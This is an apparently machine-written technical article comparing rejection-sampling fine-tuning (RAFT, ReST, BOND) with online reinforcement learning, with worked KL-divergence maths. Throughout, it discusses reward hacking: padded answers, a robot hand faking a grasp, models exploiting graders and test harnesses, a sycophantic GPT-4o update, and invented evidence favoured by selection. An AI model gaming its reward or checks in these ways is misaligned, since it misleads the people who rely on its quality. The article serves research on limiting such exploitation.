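# Rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a lower-exploitation alternative to online reinforcement learning

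## Learned rewards, reward hacking and two ways of training on a score

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is a method for improving a language model using a score that rates its answers. The developer draws several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them, and trains the model to reproduce the best ones, much as if people had written them. Online reinforcement learning uses the same kind of score but has no fixed set of examples. It draws a small batch of answers, shifts the model slightly towards those that scored well and away from those that scored badly, then draws the next batch from the updated model, repeating this for thousands of steps. Both methods are part of post-training, the stage of development that turns a model that has only learned to continue text into one that answers questions and follows instructions.

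Both methods respond only to the score, which is an imperfect measure of quality, so a model can score higher without getting better, or while getting worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or exploitation. There are decent reasons to expect less of it from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the simpler method, but also to suspect that the method only looks safer because developers stop it earlier.

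### How preferences become a score

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy.

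Some tasks have a checkable reward, which a program can compute. For example, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems using a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer and counts 2/4 and 1/2 as equal. Most of what people want from a chat model cannot be checked this way, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgement.

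Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, sets out the standard recipe. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, r(x, y). The training then rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which ties the scores of two answers to the probability that a judge prefers the first:

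P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), averaged over all the comparisons, where y₁ is the answer people chose. This loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the other, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 4 is only meaningful relative to other scores.

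The result is a proxy reward, which can differ from the true reward, the quality that the developer cares about, for several reasons. The comparisons cover a tiny share of the answers a model could write, and the network fits even those imperfectly. The people comparing answers also make mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball. A perfect reward model of those human judgements would still have rewarded the trick. Checkable rewards are also proxies, though narrower ones. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on the subject describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

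Researchers can't ask a human to judge every answer in a long experiment, so they often treat a large reward model's score as the truth and call it the gold reward. Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. This setup lets researchers measure the gap between the proxy and gold rewards, but it leaves out the errors that people make.

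### Long answers

Length is the plainest example of reward hacking. Annotators may unconsciously mistake a longer answer for a more thorough one (*Beyond Reward Hacking*, 2025), and a reward model trained on their choices then gives longer answers higher scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, an online algorithm, on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, a collection of long-form questions and answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they sorted answers into bins of similar length, the reward gain within bins was only 2% of the total, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing more. The within-bin share was larger on the other two datasets, at 27% and 53%.

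Singhal and colleagues also trained a model without the reward model, rewarding only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated judges preferred the result to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training with the learned reward. Those judges were language models and may share the bias toward length. Longer answers can also be better for readers who want more detail. But a reward model that performs only slightly better than a length target is measuring very little of what its developers intended.

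Developers have since tried to train this preference away, with mixed success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. They paired wrong answers with correct ones that were either concise or padded to an average of 477 words. All five models showed a significant length effect. An older model overrated the padded answers, while several recent ones penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A policy trained on such a score would learn to shorten its answers even when that made them less accurate.

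### When more training makes things worse

Reward hacking can begin while the model is still improving overall. Overoptimisation is the later stage, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. It differs from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks the true reward. Lambert gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model validate nearly anything a user told it. The training metrics looked good and test users preferred the new version, yet OpenAI withdrew it three days after release.

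Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a proxy reward can diverge from the true reward. In the first, the proxy equals the true reward plus random noise, so selecting high-scoring answers favors lucky ones as well as good ones. If noise and quality are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is real, and the true reward keeps rising. The second occurs when training moves the policy outside the range of answers on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may well be better up to a few hundred words, but the reward model extends that rule to a few thousand, where it is false. Gao and colleagues expect this second mechanism to account for most of the decline they observed, so it matters how far each training method moves a policy from its starting point.

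The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training, it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

summed over all answers y and averaged over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and the trained model gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gave once in a thousand tries, it is 6.9 nats.

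PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, normally works in this setting with a reward that includes a charge for divergence. It maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own answers, and β sets the price of a nat. At β = 0.1, a change that costs 5 nats pays for itself only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.5. When Singhal and colleagues tripled this price, from 0.04 to 0.12, the WebGPT answers came out at 120 tokens instead of 230. The reward fell as well, and simulated judges chose the result over ordinary PPO only 45% of the time, so the penalty had held back some useful learning along with the padding.

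How many nats are worth spending depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the gain in true reward cannot exceed

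s √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a certain K, further divergence buys nothing, and that point recedes only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, fitted the square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern closely. The bound covers any policy that learns about quality only through the comparisons, so no choice of training method gets round it.

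### Fresh answers and fixed batches

In each step of PPO, the current policy generates answers and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected reward, and the advantage is the score minus this estimate. The update then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update.

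GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, does without the value model. It draws a group of answers to the same prompt and computes for each answer i

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. (Lanchantin and colleagues use a variant that subtracts the mean and skips the division.)

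Rejection-sampling fine-tuning replaces this loop with a round of sampling, scoring, selecting and ordinary supervised training. The examples stay fixed while the model trains on them. Suppose the reward model scores longer answers too highly. Selection then favours the longer answers among those the old model wrote, and training moves the policy towards them and no further in that round. In online training, the policy starts to write slightly longer answers, the next batch is sampled from the updated policy, and the longest answers in that batch are longer still.

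Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 230 for PPO trained with a learned reward. On a dialogue dataset, the longest of eight averaged 117 tokens, while the PPO answers averaged 94. A fixed sample can contain many bad answers, and a rule that selects directly for a flaw will pick them.

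The line between the two regimes is also blurry. A second round of rejection sampling draws its answers from the model that the first round produced, and developers can make the rounds short. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates between refreshes of the answer-generating model, from one (fully online) to infinity (offline, because the model never refreshes). They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, so the results apply to rejection sampling only by analogy. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, offline training reached 53.7%, a refresh every 100 updates reached 58.9%, and the fully online runs landed within a point of that. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges open-ended answers, the win rate was 53.2% offline, 81.6% with a refresh every 10 updates and 83.1% online. Occasional refreshes therefore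 gave nearly all the benefit of online training, but these benchmarks do not measure whether they also bring nearly all of the exploitation.

Even in training that everybody calls online, an answer may not come entirely from the current version of the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a system that swaps in new weights while answers are still being generated, so one version of the model can begin a sentence and a later version can finish it. Some researchers also use "online" for a process in which people keep supplying new comparisons and the developer retrains the reward model. Here the word refers only to where the answers come from.

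### Less exploitation, compared with what?

The claim that rejection-sampling fine-tuning exploits a reward model less than online reinforcement learning is ambiguous unless the comparison specifies what it holds equal. One could stop both methods at the same proxy reward, the same KL divergence or the same amount of compute. One could also run each as developers normally do, which might mean comparing a few rounds of selection with thousands of online updates. A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on this choice. A selection run ends 2 nats from its reference model, while an online run passes through several intermediate points and ends much further away. The example measures exploitation by the gap between proxy and true reward.

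| Basis of comparison | Selection: proxy, true (gap) | Online: proxy, true (gap) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal KL, 2 nats | 1.0, 0.80 (0.20) | 0.5, 0.45 (0.05) |
| Equal proxy reward | 1.0, 0.80 (0.20) | 1.0, 0.75 (0.25) |
| Equal compute | 1.0, 0.80 (0.20) | 1.3, 0.90 (0.40) |
| Normal use | 1.0, 0.80 (0.20) | 1.6, 0.85 (0.75) |

Online training is less exploitative than selection in the top row but much more exploitative in the bottom row. It overoptimises between the last two rows, yet still ends with a better model than selection does. Someone who wants the smallest gap would therefore choose a different method from someone who wants the highest true reward.

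Gao and colleagues found something like the contrast between the top two rows in real experiments comparing PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Best-of-n improved and overoptimised faster than PPO at equal KL, but the two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare methods, since a policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a tiny change in the right direction can greatly alter its behaviour. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes, which is 1.8 nats for n = 16 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. These figures describe the sampling procedure, and a model fine-tuned on the selected answers may diverge by a different amount.

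A comparison at equal compute depends on what one counts, because rejection sampling generates many answers that it discards, while PPO keeps up to four large models in memory. Comparing the methods as they are normally used matters most to a developer choosing between them, but it doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of how much it optimises. A method that exploits the reward less because it optimises less has no advantage over stopping an online run early.

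There are three competing views on selecting from fixed samples as a way to limit exploitation. The first is that it works, because training can only make outputs the model already produces more common, and each round ends before the policy can follow a flaw in the reward any further. The second is that repeated selection leads to the same exploitation, because each new round samples from a policy that the previous round has already pushed towards the flaw. The third is that online optimisation is riskier but worth the risk, because it reaches higher true reward than selection does and developers have other ways to limit exploitation.

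## How rejection-sampling fine-tuning works: RAFT, ReST and later variants

Each of these views depends on which answers the model trains on in a round, how far that training moves the policy, and when the model samples again. Published methods differ so much on these points that "rejection sampling" can mean a single pass of supervised training or something very close to online reinforcement learning.

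### RAFT: the best answer to each prompt

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, described the plainest version, whose name stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning. A round has three steps:

1. The current model writes K answers to each of b prompts (K is the n of best-of-n).
2. The reward model scores all the answers, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.
3. The model trains on the b surviving pairs of prompt and answer with the ordinary supervised loss, −log π(y | x). The next round starts from the updated model.

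The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had already learned to imitate the preferred answers in a dataset of conversations. Dong and colleagues set b to 2,048 and K to 8, 16 or 32, and trained for two epochs (passes over the selected answers) in each round. With K = 32, the model therefore wrote 65,536 answers a round and trained on 2,048 of them. They considered a run finished when the reward stayed at about the same level for three rounds. Runs took 10 to 12 rounds with K = 16 or 32, and 15 to 18 with K = 8.

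RAFT uses only the order of the scores. If the reward model doubled all its scores, or added ten points to every answer to one prompt, RAFT would select the same answers, whereas PPO's updates depend on the size of the reward. The downside is that RAFT has no minimum score, so when all K answers to a prompt are bad, the model still trains on the least bad one, with the same weight as an excellent answer to another prompt.

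An optional KL term changes the ranking score to r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. Suppose β is 0.1. One answer scores 2.0, but the current model is 148 times as likely to write it as the starting model was, so it loses 0.5 points (log 148 is about 5). Another scores 1.8 but is only 2.7 times as likely, so it loses 0.1 and ranks higher, at 1.7 against 1.5. This restrains the policy less directly than the penalty in PPO, because it can change which answer is chosen but the model still trains on that answer at full weight. The term is zero in the first round, when the current model is the starting model. With K = 8, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point and lowered the final proxy reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

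Sampling, scoring and training run separately, so a developer needs only one model in memory at a time. The answers can also come from a model other than the one being trained. Dong and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, on answers selected from the LLaMA model, and its average proxy reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74. When it was trained on its own selected answers, the reward rose only to 0.21.

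### ReST: several passes over one pool

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the round into two loops and applied the method to machine translation. In the Grow step, the current model generates many candidate translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 1. In the Improve steps, the developer discards everything below a threshold, trains on the rest, then repeats with a higher threshold. The thresholds came from the sequence 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, sometimes after a training pass over the unfiltered pool. Each step continued from the previous step's model at a lower learning rate. The model generates a new pool only after the last Improve step. RAFT is roughly the special case with one Improve step per Grow step.

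A German–English dataset had 100 candidates per sentence, or 16 million in all, and a Chinese–English one had 25 per sentence, or 890 million. The original human translations stay in the training data, subject to the same thresholds, to keep the policy from drifting too far from them, but their effect depends on their share of the data. One human translation alongside 100 machine translations of the same sentence makes up about 1% of the data before filtering, so it has little influence unless the developer gives it extra weight or the filter removes most of the machine translations.

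Training repeatedly on one pool moves the policy less far than sampling a new pool each round. Suppose an Improve step keeps the best 10% of the pool and the model learns to reproduce exactly that distribution. Its KL divergence from the model that wrote the pool is then log(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats. Another pass over the best 5% of the same pool brings the total to 3.0 nats, because the new target replaces the old one. If the model instead writes a new pool and the developer keeps the best 10% of that, the survivors correspond to the best 1% of the original model's answers, at 4.6 nats. Resampling also changes what the reward model has to score, because the changed model can write sentences that the old one would almost never have produced, while a filter can only choose among translations already in the pool.

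On the German–English data, a model trained on the unfiltered pool had an average proxy reward of 71.9 out of 100. Four Improve steps on that pool raised it to 77.8, and a second Grow step followed by three more Improve steps raised it to 83.1. When a pool is reused, each higher threshold leaves fewer examples and a model can quickly overfit them, so Gulcehre and colleagues lowered the learning rate at each step. They also kept the checkpoint with the best reward-model score, which adds another round of selection on the proxy reward.

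### STaR and ReST-EM: keeping correct answers

When answers can be checked, the filter can keep only solutions with correct answers. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), did this before RAFT or ReST. The model writes one solution per problem, always choosing the most likely next token. If its answer is wrong, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a new solution that reaches it. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) tried such hints in preliminary experiments. The hints led to many more solutions that reached the correct answer through wrong reasoning, which a filter that checks only the final answer would keep.

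ReST-EM doesn't use STaR's hints and samples more solutions per problem, 32 for mathematics and 64 for programming. It keeps at most 10 correct solutions to each problem so that easy problems don't fill the dataset, and it leaves out human-written solutions. Like STaR, it restarts from the base model in every round. In round three, for example, the base model trains on solutions that the round-two model wrote.

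EM stands for expectation–maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. The expectation step defines a target distribution, q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) π(y | x). When r is 1 or 0, this is the model's own distribution with the wrong answers removed. The maximisation step fits the model to samples from q. With this binary reward, raising the threshold has no effect, since every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same answers. If the fit were perfect, repeating the two steps would have no effect either, because all the model's answers would already be correct. Selection by a learned score can keep raising that score, because the best of several answers beats the average as long as their scores differ.

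Later rounds of ReST-EM therefore help only when the fit is incomplete, for example by adding problems that the first model never solved. On a competition mathematics benchmark, Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On programming, which had only 2,342 training problems, a second round lowered the test score, and Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting.

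They also compared restarting with ReST's practice of continuing from the last model. The two did about equally well on the programming benchmark used for training, but restarting did much better on a different one. Restarting keeps the weights from drifting over many rounds, but it can't prevent drift in the data, because a pattern that passes the filter in round one shapes the model that generates the examples for round two.

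### One prompt, four answers

Rejection sampling and GRPO look unrelated until one writes down their updates. Both move the model's parameters in the direction

Σ wᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ more likely and wᵢ is the weight on that answer. The table shows the weights for four answers to one prompt, first with a checkable reward that only answer 1 earns, then with invented scores from a reward model.

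| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAFT weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO weight | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Learned score | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| RAFT weight | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO weight | +0.94 | +0.86 | −0.29 | −1.51 |

With the checkable reward, RAFT's weights equal the rewards, so its first update in a round is a REINFORCE update, the simplest policy gradient, which weights each answer by its reward. GRPO first subtracts the group's mean reward, so the zero weights become negative. Removing those negative terms leaves only selection, as in RAFT. With the learned scores, RAFT also ignores answer 2, which scored only 0.1 below the top answer, while GRPO reinforces both almost equally.

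Even without negative terms, RAFT makes some answers less likely whenever it makes another more likely, because probabilities sum to 1. For a single prompt with right-or-wrong rewards, RAFT and GRPO push in the same direction when averaged over many draws, provided RAFT skips prompts with no correct answer. But they differ in any particular draw. Suppose a model can give 1,000 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely, each with its own adjustable parameter. It draws four, and one is correct. GRPO moves probability from the three wrong answers to the correct one and leaves the other 996 unchanged. RAFT takes probability from all 999 other answers, including correct ones that the model didn't draw.

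Over many small draws, this can narrow the policy to whichever correct answers came up early. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, saw a similar narrowing when they trained two models on mathematics. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell much faster when the model trained only on correct answers than with GRPO.

The update also becomes less like a policy gradient within a round, because the sampling policy stays fixed while the model changes. Gulcehre and colleagues derive this for ReST, whose gradient is similar to an online one only while the model is still close to the one that generated the samples. After that, the model is fitting a fixed set of examples.

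### RAFT++: importance weights and clipping

Xiong and colleagues also tested RAFT++, which adds two parts of PPO to RAFT. For every token in a selected answer, it computes the importance ratio

sₜ = π(token) / π_old(token),

where both probabilities depend on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and π_old is the model that wrote the answer. Training then maximises the average of min(sₜ, clip(sₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where the clip function holds the ratio within the stated range. All the selected answers have positive weight, so only the upper limit has any effect. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 50% stops getting a push once it reaches 60%, until the model samples again. Plain supervised training has no such limit within a round.

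The ratio corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answers. Without clipping, the ratio gives the largest updates to tokens whose probability has already risen most, and a version with the ratio but no clipping learned less well than plain RAFT. Raising only the upper clipping limit, to 1.28, slowed the fall in entropy.

In these experiments, RAFT and RAFT++ sampled four answers to each of 1,024 prompts and trained in mini-batches of 512, so the model made only a few updates before it sampled again. This is close to online reinforcement learning without negative examples. The results are therefore weak evidence about methods like ReST, which train for a long time on one pool of samples.

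*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* also introduces Reinforce-Rej, which rejects prompts instead of individual answers. It drops a prompt if the sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and GRPO in effect already ignores these prompts. It trains on the remaining prompts with both positive and negative weights.

### BOND: the best-of-n distribution as the target

A model trained on selected answers may not match their quality. In one of the RAFT runs, the starting model's best-of-8 answers had an average proxy reward of 2.91, but the trained model averaged 2.18 on held-out prompts after all its rounds. The two averages may come from different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

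Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, make the best-of-n distribution itself the target. Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than y. If every single answer is rare, best-of-n sampling produces y with probability

πₙ(y | x) ≈ n F(y)^(n−1) π₀(y | x).

With n = 4, an answer near the top becomes four times as likely, the median answer half as likely, and an answer at the tenth percentile 250 times less likely.

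Training can bring a policy closer to this target in two ways. Minimising KL(πₙ ‖ π) amounts to supervised training on best-of-n answers, as in RAFT and Meta's recipe for Llama 2. It spreads the policy over everything that best-of-n might produce. Minimising KL(π ‖ πₙ) requires sampling answers from the policy being trained, and amounts to a policy gradient with log F(y) as the reward. This concentrates the policy on the most likely of the good answers and, used alone, can destroy variety. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two.

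In the practical version, J-BOND, the policy generates one answer to each prompt, and the anchor, a more slowly updated copy of the policy, generates two. The policy trains on the better of the anchor's answers, and its own answer incurs a penalty of log 16 (about 2.8) if it scores worse than both. J-BOND generates new answers at every step, so it is an online method despite its best-of-n target. Because the anchor moves, the selection compounds. Best-of-n sampling from a model that already reproduces best-of-n is equivalent to best-of-n² sampling from the original model, so ten rounds with n = 2, each reproduced exactly, amount to best-of-1,024.

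Sessa and colleagues show that the best-of-n distribution also solves the penalised objective J(π) that PPO maximises, if the reward is log F(y) plus a small correction and β is 1/(n − 1). Drawing more answers is therefore equivalent to lowering the KL penalty, with β at 0.33 for n = 4 and 0.067 for n = 16. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, extend the result to any rule that is more likely to accept higher-scoring samples. Each such rule implicitly maximises a reshaped reward minus a KL penalty, where the reshaped reward is the logarithm of a sample's chance of acceptance. They work with diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise in stages. One of their rules keeps a single copy of each distinct valid molecule, which raises the effective reward for unusual ones. They also propose P-GRAFT,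 which trains the model only on the early, noisy stages and uses the original model for the rest.

Classical rejection sampling accepts an answer with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward and β is the weight of PPO's KL penalty. The accepted answers then follow exactly the policy that solves PPO's objective with the ordinary reward. This method usually discards too many answers to be practical. With β = 0.1, an answer one point below the maximum is accepted about once in 22,000 draws, whereas best-of-n always yields an answer. But a perfect selector and a perfect PPO run with the same reward and penalty would end at the same policy, including any flaws that earn high reward. If rejection sampling exploits a reward less, the reason must be how far it moves the policy in practice, or what it does imperfectly.

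### What the practitioner chooses

The number of answers sampled per prompt, n, determines how selective each round is. Dong and colleagues derive a bound on how much the best of n answers can beat the average. The bound grows with √(log n), so going from 8 answers to 32 raises it by only 29%. In their runs, the final proxy reward was 2.18 with n = 8, 2.25 with n = 16 and 2.33 with n = 32. Training with n = 32 took 11 rounds and about 720,000 answers, compared with 16 or 17 rounds and 270,000 answers with n = 8. When answers can be checked for correctness, n also determines which problems contribute training examples. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, there is a 4% chance that four samples include a correct solution, and a 47% chance that 64 samples do.

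Temperature controls how varied the samples are. Dong and colleagues used values from 0.7 to 1.0, Gulcehre and colleagues 0.8, and Singh and colleagues 0.7. A low temperature gives better samples at first. In RAFT with n = 8, the starting model's best-of-8 answers had an average reward of 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 and 2.48 at 1.0. After training, the two models' rewards were almost equal, at 2.20 and 2.14, but the model trained at the higher temperature gave more varied answers. Its share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.250 to 0.263, while the other model's fell to 0.230.

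One likely reason is that sampling below a temperature of 1 itself favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability. If a model splits 90 to 10 between two answers, sampling at 0.7 splits them about 96 to 4, and training on those samples teaches the model the new split, whatever the reward. A higher temperature avoids this, but raising it too far can produce strings of random symbols. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature that still gives sensible text, with a larger n to make up for the lower average quality. At a temperature of 1.0, raising n to 32 increased the final reward to 2.29.

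The developer must also decide which answers to rank against each other. RAFT normally ranks answers to the same prompt. The alternative is to draw one answer to each of many prompts and keep the highest-scoring answers overall. That makes sense only if scores are comparable between prompts, and training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt doesn't ensure that they are. Ranking across prompts could then favour prompts that the reward model tends to score highly, regardless of how good the answers are.

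A related problem is that a single threshold, as in ReST, can leave the hardest sentences with no training examples. Gulcehre and colleagues tried a separate threshold for each sentence, based on percentiles of its candidates' scores. The results were similar to those with a single threshold, and the gains levelled off once the threshold passed the 90th percentile.

The number of rounds matters at least as much as n when the reward is a learned score. ReST used one or two Grow steps and ReST-EM up to three rounds, while RAFT ran for 10 to 18. If each round reproduced its best-of-n distribution exactly, four rounds with n = 8 would amount to best-of-4,096 from the original model. The gap between 2.91 and 2.18 in the RAFT run suggests that real fine-tuning achieves only a small part of this. Because n and the number of rounds don't determine how far a policy has moved, a developer has to measure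 the trained model's divergence from the original to find out.

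## The case that selecting from fixed samples limits exploitation

The developers of the selection methods expected them to exploit reward models less than PPO does. Gulcehre and colleagues wrote that offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset, are "less prone to reward hacking" than online ones, but that the dataset limits how good the policy can become. Dong and colleagues argued that RAFT's use of ranking would help, as would being able to inspect the selected answers. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) replaced PPO with supervised training on the best of 16 answers, hoping to reach similar rewards with less hacking.

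The case relies on five arguments. Some depend on selection itself, while others describe good practices that a developer could also adopt in an online run.

### Selection can only draw on what the model already writes

Best-of-n can return an answer only if the model writes it in one of n attempts. The chance of that is at most n times the chance of the model writing it in a single attempt. One round of best-of-32 therefore can't make any answer more than 32 times as likely, however highly the reward model scores it.

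The same reasoning gives the KL divergence of a round. Suppose that no two draws ever tie, and replace each answer with its rank u among the sampling policy's answers, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the factor by which selection has multiplied the answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm over the selected answers:

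KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The reward model has dropped out of the formula, so a round of best-of-32 moves the policy by the same amount whether the scores are excellent or worthless.

A threshold that keeps a fraction q of the answers multiplies the probability of every surviving answer by 1/q, so the divergence is −log q. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* states the general result that taking the first sample that lies in some subset gives a divergence equal to the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. Keeping half the answers gives a divergence of 0.69 nats, and keeping 1% gives 4.61.

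| n | KL from the sampling policy | Largest possible increase in an answer's probability | Threshold with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 4 times | top 53% |
| 8 | 1.20 nats | 8 times | top 30% |
| 32 | 2.50 nats | 32 times | top 8.2% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 64 times | top 4.2% |

Many papers have treated the best-of-n formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because a model can write the same answer twice. The true divergence is therefore never larger than the formula's value. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 32 and answers no likelier than one in a million, that is 0.002 nats, so the formula is nearly exact for long, varied text. It can be far too high for short answers. When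 a model chooses between two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

An older proposal shows why it is useful to limit how much more likely each answer can become. In a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced before an AAAI-16 workshop, Jessica Taylor considered agents whose stated goal leaves out something their operators care about, such as an agent that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction q of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected damage, including kinds nobody anticipated, is at most 1/q times what ordinary behaviour causes. A threshold filter on a language model's answers is a quantilizer, and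 best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q.

Limiting KL divergence alone is a much weaker constraint than selecting from fixed samples. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of answers, best-of-32 can raise it to 3.2% at most, even if the reward model always ranks it first. A policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-32, 2.50 nats, but no other constraint could show the behaviour in 46% of its answers. A developer can stop an online run at 2.50 nats, but that does not impose best-of-32's cap on any particular answer, so this part of the argument rests on selection itself.

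Staying close to the sampling policy also means the reward model scores answers similar to those it was trained on. Gulcehre and colleagues found that their reward models generalised worse as the policy moved away from the model that had written the data. In the first round the policy has not yet moved, because the starting model writes every answer.

The guarantee covers only the selected answers, and a model trained on them can exceed the limit. RAFT trains for two passes on one selected answer per prompt, which can make that answer far more than n times as likely, and a habit learned on some prompts can spread to others. The limit is also relative to the model that generated the samples, so it resets with each new round.

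### How a few nats can still do harm

KL divergence does not measure the consequences of a change in behaviour. If a model goes from opening 1% of its answers with a greeting to opening 99% of them that way, it has moved about 4.5 nats, but the change is harmless. A much smaller shift can be dangerous if it makes harmful behaviour more likely.

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain invented evidence, and that the reward model scores these answers above all others. Best-of-n then selects one whenever any appear among the n samples, so their share of the selected answers is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 3.9% for n = 4, 28% for n = 32 and 47% for n = 64. At n = 32, a fault that a tester might have missed in a short trial affects more than a quarter of the training data after a single round, with a KL divergence of 2.50 nats.

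Averaging the KL divergence over prompts can hide the damage almost completely. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand, a model gave a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries before training and always gives it afterward. The divergence on those prompts is 6.9 nats, but they add only 0.007 nats to the average. If the model reproduced the selected distribution exactly, one round of best-of-n couldn't cause a change this extreme, because the cap applies to each prompt separately. But a developer who watches only the average KL wouldn't notice if the fine-tuned model had exceeded the cap on a few prompts.

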